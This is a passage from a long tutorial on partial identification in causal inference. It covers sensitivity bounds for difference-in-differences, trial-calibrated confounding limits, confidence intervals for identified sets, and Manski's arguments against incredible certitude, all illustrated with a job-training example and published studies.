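|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t| \;\le\; \bar M \,\max_{s<0}|\delta_{s+1}-\delta_s| \qquad \text{for } t \ge 0 .
$$

With M̄ = 1, the trends in the murder rates of Virginia and Maryland could have differed by up to 2.3 in 1989 and by up to another 2.3 in 1990. The effect of the law in 1990 is then between −5.46 and 3.74 (−0.86 ± 4.6). Manski and Pepper's limit of 2.3 for the two years together gives −3.16 to 1.44. A separate limit for each year uses the evidence more consistently, because the record of 1970 to 1988 measures differences over single years. For burglary in 2005, however, the limit would be 17 × 136 = 2,312, several times the burglary rate, and we could learn almost nothing about the law from the data.

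Some departures build up gradually, such as a slow change in the kinds of work people do. For these, Rambachan and Roth offer a *smoothness* restriction, which limits how much the slope of the difference can change from one period to the next:

$$
|(\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t)-(\delta_t-\delta_{t-1})| \;\le\; M .
$$

If M is zero, the difference in trends continues in a straight line. Virginia's murder rate rose by 0.31 more than Maryland's between 1987 and 1988, so it would have risen by another 0.62 more by 1990, and the estimated effect would be −0.86 − 0.62 = −1.48. For a general M, the effect lies within 3M of −1.48, because a change of slope in 1989 also affects 1990. But the restriction suits these data badly, because the difference between the states' yearly changes was 0.31 in 1988 and as large as 2.3 in another year, which looks more like a series of shocks than a smooth trend.

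### A tax cut and a bargaining law

In the 2022 draft of their article, Rambachan and Roth apply relative magnitudes to France's July 2009 cut in value-added tax on sit-down restaurants, from 19.6% to 5.5%. Youssef Benzarti and Dorian Carloni compared restaurants with other service firms and found that the cut raised restaurants' profits considerably. The two groups' profits had already moved differently between 2006 and 2007, and a test rejects parallel trends (p < 0.01).

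A researcher who relied on the test alone would have to discard the study. With M̄ = 1, which lets the later differences be as large as the largest earlier one, the confidence interval for the effect on log profits in 2009 is 0.07 to 0.31, or an increase of about 7 to 36%. The interval first includes zero when M̄ is about 2. A sceptic therefore has to believe that something other than the tax cut affected restaurants in 2009 about twice as strongly as anything in the earlier years. This is plausible, because France was in a deep recession that year.

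For the average effect over the four years after the cut, the interval at M̄ = 1 is about twice as wide and includes zero. Restaurants and other firms had more time to diverge, so the evidence supports a conclusion about the first year but not the whole period.

The smoothness restriction fits another of their examples better. Michael Lovenheim and Alexander Willen studied how laws in some American states that required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions affected pupils' employment as adults. Their main worry was slow change that differed between states. For women, the ordinary estimate 15 years after a law is negative and statistically significant. But women's employment was already on a downward path before the laws, and the estimate lies above the line that continues this path. The estimated effect is therefore positive and significant if M is zero. It stops being significant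 when M reaches about 0.01 percentage points, and the negative effect for men disappears at about the same value.

Rambachan and Roth judge this number by comparing it with research on teachers. A teacher one standard deviation better than average raises pupils' adult employment by 0.4 percentage points, so an M of 0.01 lets the slope change each year by the equivalent of one fortieth of a standard deviation of teacher quality. If the slope changes by that much in the same direction every year, the departure after 15 years is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + … + 15) = 1.2 percentage points, or three standard deviations. An analyst should report both the yearly and the 15-year figures, because a reader who readily accepts the first may find the second excessive.

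### Calibration against a randomised trial

If the treatment was in use before the records begin, there may be no untreated years to learn from. A randomised trial can then provide the evidence. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) assume that the people in the trial resemble some of those in the observational data, and they measure hidden confounding with Tan's Λ.

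The method reverses the usual sensitivity analysis. The analyst uses the observational data to bound the effect for people like those in the trial, starting at Λ = 1, and raises Λ until the interval is compatible with the trial's result, allowing for sampling error in both. Hidden confounding must be at least that strong. In the training example, the interval at Λ = 1 is the single value 0.30. Suppose a separate trial trained a random sample of the same population and found an effect of 0.10. The interval first reaches 0.10 when Λ is about 1.6, so smaller values are incompatible with the trial's result.

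De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied this to the Women's Health Initiative, a large American study of hormone replacement therapy that included both a trial and an observational part. The therapy appeared to protect women against heart disease and stroke in the observational data, but appeared to raise their risk in the trial. Researchers later traced much of the conflict to how long ago women had started the therapy. Many women in the observational part had taken it for years, and this group may have excluded women who had fared badly early on.

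| Outcome and women included | Λ at which the interval first includes zero | Smallest Λ compatible with the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, all women | 1.164 | 1.224 |
| Heart disease, no earlier users | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Stroke, all women | 1.172 | 1.207 |
| Stroke, no earlier users | 1.017 | 1.052 |

When the smallest compatible Λ is larger than the breakdown point, hidden confounding is strong enough to overturn the observational finding. This holds in every row except heart disease among women who had not used the therapy before. For stroke, it holds even after the earlier users are removed, which fits other experts' view that further hidden factors remain. All the values are close to 1, so a little confounding was enough to reverse the apparent benefit. An analyst who had limited Λ to 1.1, thinking that generous, would have reached the wrong conclusion about all women.

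A sensitivity analysis needs a maximum for Λ, but the trial supplies only a minimum. The two can be far apart if the hidden characteristics affect who is treated but have little to do with the outcome. The method also misses biases that cancel out on average, and it can count a real difference between the two groups' responses to treatment as confounding. It doesn't limit confounding among people unlike those in the trial, who are often the reason for using observational data. For instance, a trial that excluded women over 80 provides no direct evidence about how strongly hidden characteristics affect their treatment.

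### What an analyst can say about the future

Each of these limits depends on an assumption that the evidence cannot confirm. Past departures need not limit future ones, and departures measured in one group need not limit those in another. (The same is true of benchmarks based on measured characteristics, even in the formal version that *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) proposes, where hidden confounding is at most a multiple of measured confounding.)

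The past is an especially poor guide when the reason for the treatment is also a reason for the outcome to change. People often join training programmes after losing a job. Their earnings fall relative to other people's just before they enrol, and would probably recover somewhat without any training. Economists call this fall *Ashenfelter's dip*. An analyst who knows about it can improve on a general limit, for example by assuming that the later departure is a recovery no larger than a chosen multiple of the earlier fall. Similarly, a state might pass a gun law because crime is rising unusually fast. The years after the law would then be unusual too, so the earlier years would understate the possible departure.

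An analyst can still compare the departure that would overturn a conclusion with those in the record. The difference-in-differences estimate suggests that Virginia's law reduced murder in 1990, but that claim fails if the two states' changes would have differed by more than 0.86 over two years without the law. Before the law, they differed by more than that in at least a quarter of the single-year comparisons, so the claim is weak even if the future resembles the past. The finding about French restaurants is stronger, because only a departure larger than any in the record would overturn it.

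The analyst can also look for an event that would push the departure past the limit. For the French tax cut, the analyst can check whether restaurants and other service firms diverged in 2009 in neighbouring countries that had the recession but no tax cut. Untreated groups can show whether an old limit still holds, as Maryland's burglary rate did. Instead of setting a hard limit, the analyst can assign probabilities to departures of different sizes, as Kwon and Roth (2024) propose in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*. This suits people who think a very large departure is unlikely but possible, although they have to defend the probabilities as much as they would a limit.

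A longer record makes any of these answers more convincing. A post on the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog argues for more periods of earlier data, partly because they give a difference in trends more chances to appear. When the limits are based on the largest past departure, a short record also makes the intervals too narrow. If Manski and Pepper had used only 1987 and 1988, their limits for murder would have been 0.39 for the change over time and 1.88 for the gap between states. The first limit would have implied that the law raised Virginia's 1990 murder rate by 0.67 to 1.45, and the second that the law lowered it by 0.86 to 4.62.

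## Add sampling error and check whether a narrow interval is misleading

The bounds for the training example so far assume that the recorded shares are exact. If the organisers survey only 1,000 people, the shares will vary by chance from one sample to the next, and so will the bounds. Analysts allow for this with a *confidence interval*, a range computed by a method that captures the quantity of interest in, say, 95% of samples. When an effect is partially identified, they can design the interval to capture either the true effect or the whole identified set.

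### Covering the effect or the whole identified set

Early confidence intervals for bounds aimed to contain the whole set. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposed intervals that aim to contain the true effect, which can be shorter. The true effect can be close to only one end of a wide set. If it is at the upper bound, the interval misses it only when the estimated upper bound comes out too low, because the lower bound is too far away to matter. The full 5% allowance for error can therefore go to one end. Each end of the interval has to extend only 1.64 standard errors beyond the estimated bound, compared with 1.96 to cover the whole set. (The standard error measures the typical chance error in an estimate.)

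In the training example, the lower bound of −0.35 is minus the share of people who either took the course and are jobless (0.15) or did not take it and have a job (0.20). In a random sample of 1,000, a share of 0.35 has a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65/1,000) = 0.015. The upper bound is exactly 1 higher in every sample, so it has the same standard error. The 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.375 to 0.675, and the interval for the whole identified set runs from −0.380 to 0.680. With 100,000 people, the interval for the effect runs from −0.352 to 0.652, which is only about 4% narrower.

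Molinari gives two reasons to prefer covering the whole set. A policymaker who plans for the worst case needs to know where it lies, and may not be satisfied with an interval that often cuts off one end of the set. In some studies there is also no single true value. For example, when people answer a question about the chance of a future event with a range such as 20% to 40%, their average belief is a range.

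The multiple of 1.64 is too small when the identified set is narrow compared with the sampling error, because the interval can then miss the effect at either end. If the set is a single point, the interval contains it in only 90% of samples. Using 1.64 can also make a result look more precise when data are missing. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question and half say yes. The ordinary 95% interval is 0.062 wide. If one person had not answered, the bounds would be 0.001 apart, and an interval extending 1.64 standard errors beyond each bound would be only 0.053 wide.

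Imbens and Manski avoid this by letting the multiple C depend on the estimated width Δ̂:

$$
\Phi\!\left(C+\frac{\hat\Delta}{s}\right)-\Phi(-C)=0.95 .
$$

Here s is the larger of the two bounds' standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. C is 1.96 when the estimated width is zero, 1.77 when it is s/2, and 1.68 when it is s. As the width grows further, C quickly approaches 1.64.

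*More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2007) shows that this construction implicitly assumes the estimate of the width is exceptionally accurate when the true width is close to zero. The assumption generally holds when the estimated upper bound can never fall below the estimated lower bound, as with the no-assumption bounds and Lee's bounds for the Job Corps. It fails when the two bounds come from different comparisons, because errors in the estimates can then put the upper bound below the lower one. Stoye's correction treats the width as zero when choosing the multiple, unless the estimated width exceeds a threshold. A set that might be a single point then gets the larger multiple, which makes the interval somewhat too wide in borderline cases.

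How much sampling error matters depends on how much the analyst has assumed. The table shows 95% intervals for the effect in the training example, assuming that the sample's shares exactly match the population's and that half of the people in the sample were invited.

| Assumptions | Bounds | Interval, 1,000 people | Interval, 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.35 to 0.65 | −0.375 to 0.675 | −0.352 to 0.652 |
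| Valid invitation | 0.04 to 0.44 | −0.012 to 0.487 | 0.035 to 0.445 |
| Valid invitation, monotone response and selection | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.129 to 0.349 | 0.175 to 0.305 |
| Exogenous selection | 0.30 | 0.241 to 0.359 | 0.294 to 0.306 |

With 1,000 people, sampling error accounts for about a twentieth of the confidence interval's width with no assumptions, a fifth with a valid invitation, nearly half when the direction assumptions are added, and all of it under exogenous selection. The bounds from the invitation imply that the course helps on average, but the organisers would need about 1,700 people for the confidence interval to exclude zero. Molinari recommends reporting the estimated bounds alongside the confidence interval so that readers can see how much of the width comes from sampling error.

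An analyst can sometimes reduce the sampling error without collecting more data. *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects* (Chang, Miles and colleagues, 2026) considers sensitivity analyses in which the analyst knows that some measured characteristics are unrelated to each other. Using this knowledge makes the estimated bounds more precise but doesn't bring the true bounds closer together.

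All these intervals assume a random sample from a much larger population, which is why Manski and Pepper calculated none for the American states.

### Why intersected bounds come out too narrow

Using an instrument means taking the highest of several lower bounds and the lowest of several upper bounds. When these bounds are estimated, chance tends to make the highest lower bound too high and the lowest upper bound too low, so the estimated range is usually too narrow.

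Suppose the organisers had sent ten versions of the invitation, each to 100 people, and all ten worked equally well. With every version, 56% of the recipients would train and find jobs and 20% would stay away, so the mean of Y(1) would lie between 0.56 and 0.76. Each estimated lower bound has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of the ten lower bounds would average 0.636, and the lowest of the ten upper bounds would average 0.694. By combining these two bounds, the analyst would typically report a range about 0.06 wide when the true range is 0.20 wide.

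Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009), in *Intersection Bounds*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2013, correct each estimate before choosing among them. If group v gives an estimated lower bound θ̂(v) with standard error s(v), the corrected lower bound is

$$
\max_v\left[\hat\theta(v)-k\,s(v)\right].
$$

The upper bound is the smallest of the upper estimates after adding k standard errors to each. The value of k depends on the likely size of the largest chance error among the groups. For ten separate groups, k = 1.50 makes the estimated lower bound as likely to be too low as too high, and k = 2.57 gives a 95% confidence limit. With k = 1.50, the range in the example would average 0.562 to 0.758, almost exactly the true range.

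When the groups' true bounds differ, no estimator is unbiased in general. Chernozhukov and colleagues aim for the weaker property that the estimated lower bound is below the true one at least half the time and the estimated upper bound is above the true one at least half the time.

Because the correction is larger for imprecise estimates, a small group with an extreme result is less likely to set the bound. For example, Chernozhukov and colleagues used test scores as a monotone instrument to bound the share of people with average scores who would earn more than $24 an hour if they had a college degree. The uncorrected upper bound came from people with very high scores, where the estimate was least precise. After the correction, the bound came from people with quite a different score.

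An analyst who skips the correction and attaches a margin of error to the selected estimate makes a second mistake. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) points out that this margin ignores the uncertainty in the estimates that were not selected. The ordinary bootstrap, which recalculates the bounds on random resamples of the data, doesn't generally solve the problem either.

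In the training example, the bias hardly matters. The invited half gives a lower bound of 0.56 for the mean of Y(1), and the uninvited half gives 0.14. With 1,000 people, these bounds are about 15 standard errors apart, so chance will not change which is higher. Chernozhukov and colleagues' method includes a step that drops groups this far from the best one, so no bias is left to correct. The bias is largest when many groups give similar bounds and each group is small.

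### Ranges that are narrow because assumptions nearly conflict

A range can also be narrow because the assumptions are false. Under monotone response and monotone selection, the ATE lies between zero and the participants' job rate minus the others' job rate. If 45% of participants had found jobs instead of 70%, and the others' rate was still 40%, the range would be 0 to 0.05, which looks like a precise finding that the course makes little difference. If both rates had been 40%, the range would be a single value, zero, and if the participants' rate had been any lower, the range would be empty.

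A range of 0 to 0.05 is therefore close to a contradiction. The figures of 45% and 40% could also arise if a job centre had filled the course with the people who had been out of work longest. Perhaps only 20% of them would have found jobs without the course, while 65% of the others would have found jobs with it. The course would then raise the job rate by 25 percentage points in both groups, five times the upper bound.

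The limits on Virginia's murder rate in the right-to-carry study behave the same way, because the time limit and the interstate limit contradict each other when they add up to less than 3.80. The table shows how the estimated effect changes as an analyst tightens both limits together.

| Each limit | Effect of the law on the murder rate | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | −2.94 to 1.26 | 4.20 |
| 3.0 | −1.94 to 0.26 | 2.20 |
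| 2.0 | −0.94 to −0.74 | 0.20 |
| 1.9 | −0.84 | 0 |
| 1.8 | No value fits | None |

With equal limits of 1.9, the assumptions give a single number, −0.84, as if the effect were point identified. Any tighter equal limits contradict the data. This value implies a rate without the law exactly halfway between the two observed rates. That midpoint results from choosing equal limits and is not separate evidence about the law.

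This kind of warning is possible only with refutable assumptions. Exogenous selection is not refutable, because it can shrink the set to a point but, as Molinari notes, can never make it empty.

### When a straight line is the false assumption

Molinari describes research by the economists Maria Ponomareva and Elie Tamer on how false functional-form assumptions affect bounds in a regression where the researcher knows each outcome only within a bracket. In an invented example, a survey records hourly wages in brackets $4 wide. The mean wage is between $10 and $14 for people with 10 years of schooling, and between $20 and $24 for people with 14 years. The analyst assumes that the mean wage rises in a straight line with schooling. The possible slopes depend on the bracket for people with 12 years.

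| Mean wage at 12 years | Dollars per year of schooling, assuming a straight line |
|---|---|
| $15 to $19 | 1.50 to 3.50 |
| $12 to $16 | 2.00 to 3.00 |
| $11 to $15 | 2.50 |
| $10 to $14 | No line fits |

The brackets are equally wide in every row, so the data are equally detailed. The range of slopes narrows because the relation becomes more curved, so fewer straight lines pass through all three brackets. In the row with the single value 2.50, the true means could be $13, $14 and $21. Wages would then rise by $0.50 a year before 12 years of schooling and by $3.50 a year after it, so the return would not be $2.50 at any level.

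Ponomareva and Tamer recommend bounding the slope of the best straight-line approximation. If the three groups are equally large, that slope depends only on the means at 10 and 14 years, so its range is 1.50 to 3.50 in every row. This range is wider, but it cannot be empty, and it has a clear meaning even when the true relation is not a straight line.

### Confidence intervals when the assumptions are false

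Sampling error makes the problem harder to see. Most confidence intervals for partially identified effects contain every value that a statistical test doesn't reject. If the assumptions are badly wrong, the test rejects every value and the interval is empty. If they are slightly less wrong, the test narrowly fails to reject a few values and the interval is very short.

Suppose two separate groups of people give an estimated lower bound of 0.12 and an estimated upper bound of 0.04, each with a standard error of 0.03. Although the lower bound is above the upper bound, subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the lower and adding 1.64 to the upper still gives an interval, from 0.071 to 0.089. That interval is much narrower than the margin of error on either bound.

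*Misspecified Moment Inequality Models* (Andrews and Kwon, 2024) calls it *spurious precision* when false assumptions make an interval misleadingly narrow. The paper's confidence sets avoid this by targeting a *pseudo-true* value, the best compromise when no value satisfies all the assumptions. The paper also shows that specification tests, which check whether the data contradict the model, are relatively weak against a range of false models, so passing one is limited reassurance. With one upper and one lower bound, the leading test rejects the model only when the interval is empty, so it would not reject a model that gives the interval from 0.071 to 0.089.

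*A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (Stoye, 2020) offers an easier remedy for that case. When the two bounds are estimated from different people, the analyst calculates the usual interval with 1.64 standard errors. The analyst then averages the two bounds, giving more weight to the more precise one, and forms a second interval extending 1.96 standard errors of that average on each side. The reported interval covers everything in either interval. In the example, the average is 0.08 with a standard error of 0.021, so the interval runs from 0.038 to 0.122.

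Stoye developed the method after Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth asked him about this problem. They had estimated bounds on people's behaviour in experimental games, using different participants for the upper and lower bounds. In an effort task with no bonus, the estimated lower bound (0.343) was above the upper bound (0.331). The two were so close that chance could easily have reversed them, and no specification test would have rejected the model. Stoye's interval was 0.318 to 0.356, slightly shorter than the 0.315 to 0.358 from a standard method.

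The method guarantees a sensible width, but if the assumptions fail, the interval covers a compromise between two contradictory bounds. Stoye acknowledges that this compromise value may have no clear practical meaning. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) extends the approach to more complicated models, with a compromise value that does not depend on which inequalities the researcher uses to describe the model.

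### Reporting a result after the data refute an assumption

Some researchers report an estimate even when their model fails a test, arguing that a large enough sample will reject almost any model. Masten and Poirier (2018), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, reply that researchers can always weaken assumptions until the data no longer contradict them. They also cite a 1989 comparison by James Heckman and Joseph Hotz, in which estimates from models that failed specification tests were much further from experimental results than those from models that passed.

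Masten and Poirier replace each suspect assumption with a limit on how far it can fail, as in a sensitivity analysis, and look for the smallest limits that the data do not contradict. These smallest limits form the *falsification frontier*. The range of effects along the frontier is the *falsification adaptive set*, which an analyst can calculate without choosing a sensitivity parameter. If the data do not contradict the original model, this set is the same as that model's result.

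Suppose the organisers of the training course also text reminders to a random half of the population. The invitation letter raised participation by 60 percentage points and the job rate by 18 points, which implies an effect of 0.30. The reminders raised participation by 20 points and the job rate by 10 points, which implies 0.50. If the course has the same effect on everyone and neither message affects jobs directly, the two estimates cannot both be right.

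If the effect is 0.30, the reminders must have raised the job rate directly by 4 points. If it is 0.50, the letter must have lowered the job rate directly by 12 points. Effects in between require some of both direct effects, so the falsification adaptive set runs from 0.30 to 0.50. The data do not show which value in this range is correct, but the organisers may have other information that does. If the texts mentioned a jobs fair, a direct effect of 4 points from the reminders is believable, and the organisers could report 0.30 as the result for that point on the frontier. They could also go beyond the frontier and allow direct effects of up to 3 points for the letter and 6 for the reminders. The effect would then be between 0.25 and 0.35.

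The refuted assumption may also be that the course affects everyone equally. Letters and reminders could persuade different people to attend, and the course might help one group more than the other. Masten and Poirier therefore also analyse a model in which effects differ between people. They warn that the frontier never shows which assumption is false. Passing the test would not prove the instruments valid either, because two instruments with the same bias would give similar estimates.

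The same approach changes the conclusion about Virginia's murder rate. The difference over time and the difference between states cannot both be zero, so the frontier consists of every pair of limits that adds up to 3.80. The effect of the law along this frontier ranges from −2.74 to 1.06, which are the estimates from each exact assumption alone, so the law could have raised or lowered the murder rate.

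### Checks before reporting a narrow interval

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the estimated bounds with the confidence interval | How much of the width more data could remove | False assumptions |
| Correct intersected bounds for their precision | A range that is narrow because of chance differences between groups | An invalid instrument |
| Tighten the limits until no value fits | A range that is narrow because the assumptions almost conflict | False assumptions that agree with each other |
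| Run a specification test | A serious conflict between the assumptions and the data | Smaller conflicts, especially in small samples |
| Drop each assumption in turn | Which assumption does most of the narrowing | Whether that assumption is true |

In the training example, the narrowest range, excluding point estimates, is 0.18 to 0.30. It relies on the invitation, monotone response and monotone selection. The range would be empty if its lower end, the effect of the invitation on the job rate, exceeded its upper end, the raw difference in job rates between participants and others. With 1,000 people, the gap of 0.12 between them has a standard error of about 0.028, so the estimates are more than four standard errors from contradicting the assumptions.

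Only monotone selection keeps the upper bound at 0.30, so the claim that the course raises the job rate by no more than 30 percentage points depends entirely on who signed up. If a job centre had sent the people with the worst prospects, the assumption would be wrong, but every check that uses only these records could still pass. To test it, the organisers would have to ask how people were recruited or look up how long they had been out of work before the course.

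## Match the width to what is known

The same records on the training course have given an average effect of −0.35 to 0.65, of 0.18 to 0.30, and a single value of 0.30. Only the assumptions differ, so the organisers have to decide which ones they are entitled to make. *Partial Identification in Econometrics* (Tamer, 2010) describes identification as a process that maps prior assumptions and data to information about a quantity. The width of a range is therefore right only if the assumptions behind it match the analyst's *prior information*, meaning what he or she knows apart from the data.

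If the organisers know nothing about who signed up, reporting an effect of 0.30 is too precise, because the same records are consistent with a useless course and they have no reason to rule that out. If they know that the invitation was random and that the letter contained nothing else that could help anyone find work, reporting −0.35 to 0.65 is too wide. That range leaves open the possibility that the course does harm, which they could rule out by reporting 0.04 to 0.44.

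With real data, it is easy to make bounds narrower or wider than existing knowledge justifies. Limiting Λ to 1.1 in the hormone therapy study would have made the bounds too narrow, and stopping at the worst-case bounds on wages in the Job Corps would have left them too wide.

### The law of decreasing credibility

Manski stated his law in 2003: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Adding an assumption can narrow the range but never widen it, and it never makes the full set of assumptions more likely to be true. In the training example, assuming monotone response gives a range of 0 to 0.65. Adding monotone selection narrows it to 0 to 0.30, but this range depends on both assumptions being true.

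The law ranks two lists of assumptions only when one contains the other. Monotone response alone and monotone selection alone each give a range 0.65 wide, and an analyst has to use knowledge of the course to decide which is more believable. Manski concedes that credibility may defy definition, noting that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" as "believable" and "believable" as "credible". He treats credibility as subjective and a matter of degree. Researchers who agree about the logic may still disagree about how credible an assumption is, and the disagreement can last indefinitely when no data could refute either side.

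Two careful analysts may defend different widths from the same facts, which makes it hard to match the width to what is known. The problem is less serious if they report a series of ranges, one for each added assumption, so that readers can stop at the last assumption they accept. Manski argues that the ranges from weak assumptions then show what people with different beliefs can agree on.

Suppose one person thinks that participants and non-participants are alike, so the course raises the job rate by 30 percentage points, and another thinks the course has no effect. Both beliefs are compatible with monotone response and monotone selection, so the two can agree on a range of 0 to 0.30. A third person believes that a job centre filled the course with the people who were hardest to place. She rejects monotone selection and thinks the effect is at least 0.30, so all three can agree only on a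 range of 0 to 0.65.

People who make different assumptions may agree on very little. For example, those who disagree about how the Utah judges chose sentences can agree only that the effect of residential treatment is between −0.56 and 0.36, barely narrower than the no-assumption bounds of −0.56 to 0.44.

### Incredible certitude

Manski uses *incredible certitude* to mean exact predictions that depend on assumptions nobody can defend. *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2011) sorts the practices that produce them into six kinds. The examples in the last column are invented.

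| Practice | What happens | An example with the training course |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional certitude | People accept a prediction as true although it may not be | Every official report repeats the figure of 30 points |
| Duelling certitudes | Analysts make contradictory exact predictions from different assumptions | One institute reports a gain of 30 points and another reports zero |
| Conflating science and advocacy | An analyst picks assumptions that lead to a conclusion chosen beforehand | The sponsor assumes exogenous selection because it makes the course look effective |
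| Wishful extrapolation | An analyst uses untenable assumptions to apply a finding elsewhere | An official expects the compliers' gain from people forced to attend |
| Illogical certitude | An analyst makes an error of logic | A small survey finds no significant difference, and the analyst concludes that the course does nothing |
| Media overreach | Journalists report analysis too early or exaggerate it | A newspaper announces a cure for unemployment from a draft |

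His main documented case is the scoring of American health care reform. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates how bills before Congress would affect the federal budget. On 18 March 2010, the CBO and the staff of a congressional tax committee estimated that the Affordable Care Act and a companion bill would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion between 2010 and 2019. The 25-page letter reporting this estimate gave no margin of error and did not document the method, and the *New York Times* reported the number without questioning it.

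For the following decade, the CBO gave only a "broad range", a reduction of a quarter to a half of one per cent of national income. Its director explained that a yearly projection so far ahead would not be meaningful, because changes in insurance coverage and in how doctors practise were too hard to predict. Manski points out that these changes could begin soon after the law passed, so there was no reason for the uncertainty to start in the eleventh year.

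Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the CBO, reworked the calculation with assumptions he preferred and said the law would raise deficits by $562 billion. The two figures differ by $700 billion, and neither came with a margin of error. An identified set comes from a search over everything the assumptions allow, but each of these figures came from a single set of assumptions, so they are not the ends of a range. The health department, which published its own estimates, warned that the true costs could lie outside the range of everyone's estimates.

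Manski suggests that the CBO publish a low score and a high score for each bill. Most objections to this kind of reporting concern the audience. President Lyndon Johnson reportedly told an economist, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." The econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski in 1988 that a client needs a point, not a bound. Holtz-Eakin expected Congress to be highly displeased with ranges. But officials can evidently work with them, since the Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as probability ranges since 1996, and British government departments must state upper and lower bounds for the costs and benefits of proposed laws.

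Manski (2018), in *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, considers a better defence of single numbers. Accepting one figure may help people with opposing aims reach a collective decision, which they might fail to do if each dealt with uncertainty differently. Budget rules also seem to need one number, but under Manski's proposal Congress could adopt a convention for choosing an official number within the published range. A single number also hides the value of further research, because an official who believes that the deficit will fall by exactly $138 billion has no reason to pay for a better estimate.

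Manski collected these arguments in his 2013 book, *Public Policy in an Uncertain World*, which Imbens reviewed in *Book Review Feature* (2013) and John Geweke reviewed in *Review Essay on Charles F. Manski's Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2014). Geweke calls the certitude of much policy analysis unwarranted, and adds that economists agree on Manski's remedies to varying degrees. They disagree partly about the complier effect, where Imbens's and Manski's positions conflict only when researchers leave out the bounds.

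### Are the bounds too wide to be useful?

Cochran helped propose worst-case bounds for surveys, then rejected them as too wide to be useful. If the width reflects real ignorance, his complaint is about how little is known, and narrower bounds would only hide that. In that case, Manski advises accepting that the data cannot support a stronger conclusion. Even the widest bounds on the training course rule out a gain of 70 points.

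Cochran's objection is sound when an analyst stops at the widest bounds despite knowing more. Anyone who had met a few of the participants would dismiss the extreme case behind an effect of −0.35, so an analyst who reports it as a real possibility is withholding information.

Zheng, D'Amour and Franks (2022), in *Bayesian Inference and Partial Identification in Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, study the effects of several treatments given at once, such as the effect of many genes' activity on obesity in mice. They find that their bounds on these effects are often too wide to be practically useful, and treat them as a starting point for adding scientific knowledge. One source of such knowledge is a *negative control*, a treatment known to have no effect on the outcome. Any association between the negative control and the outcome must come from confounding, so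 the association shows how large the confounding is.

For the training course, the negative control might be a pottery class at the same centre. Suppose that people who enrol in pottery have a job rate 12 points higher than similar people who enrol in nothing, and that nobody thinks pottery helps people find work. If the training course attracts keen people to the same extent, 12 of its 30 points also come from who signed up. Then b, the participants' job rate without the course, is 0.52, and the ATE lies between −0.11 and 0.39. The range is half as wide as before, and the organisers have paid for the narrowing with one assumption that they can discuss with the people who run the centre. (It does not narrow further because pottery reveals nothing about how non-participants would have done with the course.)

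### Why not choose the simplest hypothesis?

Many scientists would avoid reporting a range by choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, a rule known as Occam's razor. The philosopher Richard Swinburne argued in 1997 that, other things being equal, the simplest explanation is the most likely to be true. The economist Milton Friedman accepted in 1953 that choosing between hypotheses that fit equally well must be partly arbitrary, but he still advised scientists to choose one, partly for its simplicity.

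Manski replies that advocates of the rule rarely define simplicity, and that he knows of no serious reason to think simple hypotheses are more often true. In the training example, the rule cannot decide between two equally simple hypotheses. One is that the course explains the whole raw difference and the ATE is 0.30. The other is that the whole difference comes from who signed up and the ATE is 0.

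Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, provides a more careful defence of simplicity. Preferring simple rules can be a reliable way to learn to predict more data of the kind already collected, whether or not the truth is simple. This defence gives no reason to prefer one population in an identified set over another, because they all predict such data equally well and differ only on outcomes that nobody will see.

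### Probabilities inside the identified set

A more promising way to narrow a range is to treat some of its values as more likely than others. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst starts with a probability distribution for the unknown quantities, the *prior*. The analyst then multiplies it by the probability of the data under each possible value, the *likelihood*, and rescales the result to get the *posterior*. An interval that contains 95% of the posterior probability is a 95% *credible interval*.

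In the training example, the unknown quantities include a, the non-participants' job rate with the course, and b. Every pair of values from 0 to 1 gives the records exactly the same probability, because the records contain no outcomes of either kind. The likelihood is therefore constant in a and b:

$$
\text{posterior}(a,b \mid \text{records}) \;\propto\; \text{prior}(a,b)\times\underbrace{P(\text{records}\mid a,b)}_{\text{the same for every }a,\,b} .
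$$

Observations, however many, do not directly change the analyst's beliefs about a and b. In 1998 the econometrician Dale Poirier identified one way they can do so indirectly. If the analyst thought beforehand that a was probably close to the participants' job rate, then learning that this rate is 0.70 moves the belief about a towards 0.70. The link between the two rates comes from the prior, and no data can revise it.

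Suppose the organisers place independent uniform priors on a and b, treating every value of each as equally likely. The difference a − b then has a triangular distribution from −1 to 1 with its peak at zero, and the probability that it exceeds t is (1 − t)²/2 for t between 0 and 1. This probability is 0.025 when t is 0.776. Since the ATE is 0.15 + 0.5(a − b), its 95% credible interval is 0.15 ± 0.388, or −0.238 to 0.538. The course helps if a − b is above −0.30, which has probability 1 − 0.7²/2 = 0.755.

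The interval is about a fifth narrower than the identified set, and a probability of 0.755 could be read as moderately good evidence for the course, but neither figure comes from evidence about a or b. A larger survey would hardly change them, since the posterior standard deviation is 0.205 with 1,000 people and 0.204 with an unlimited number.

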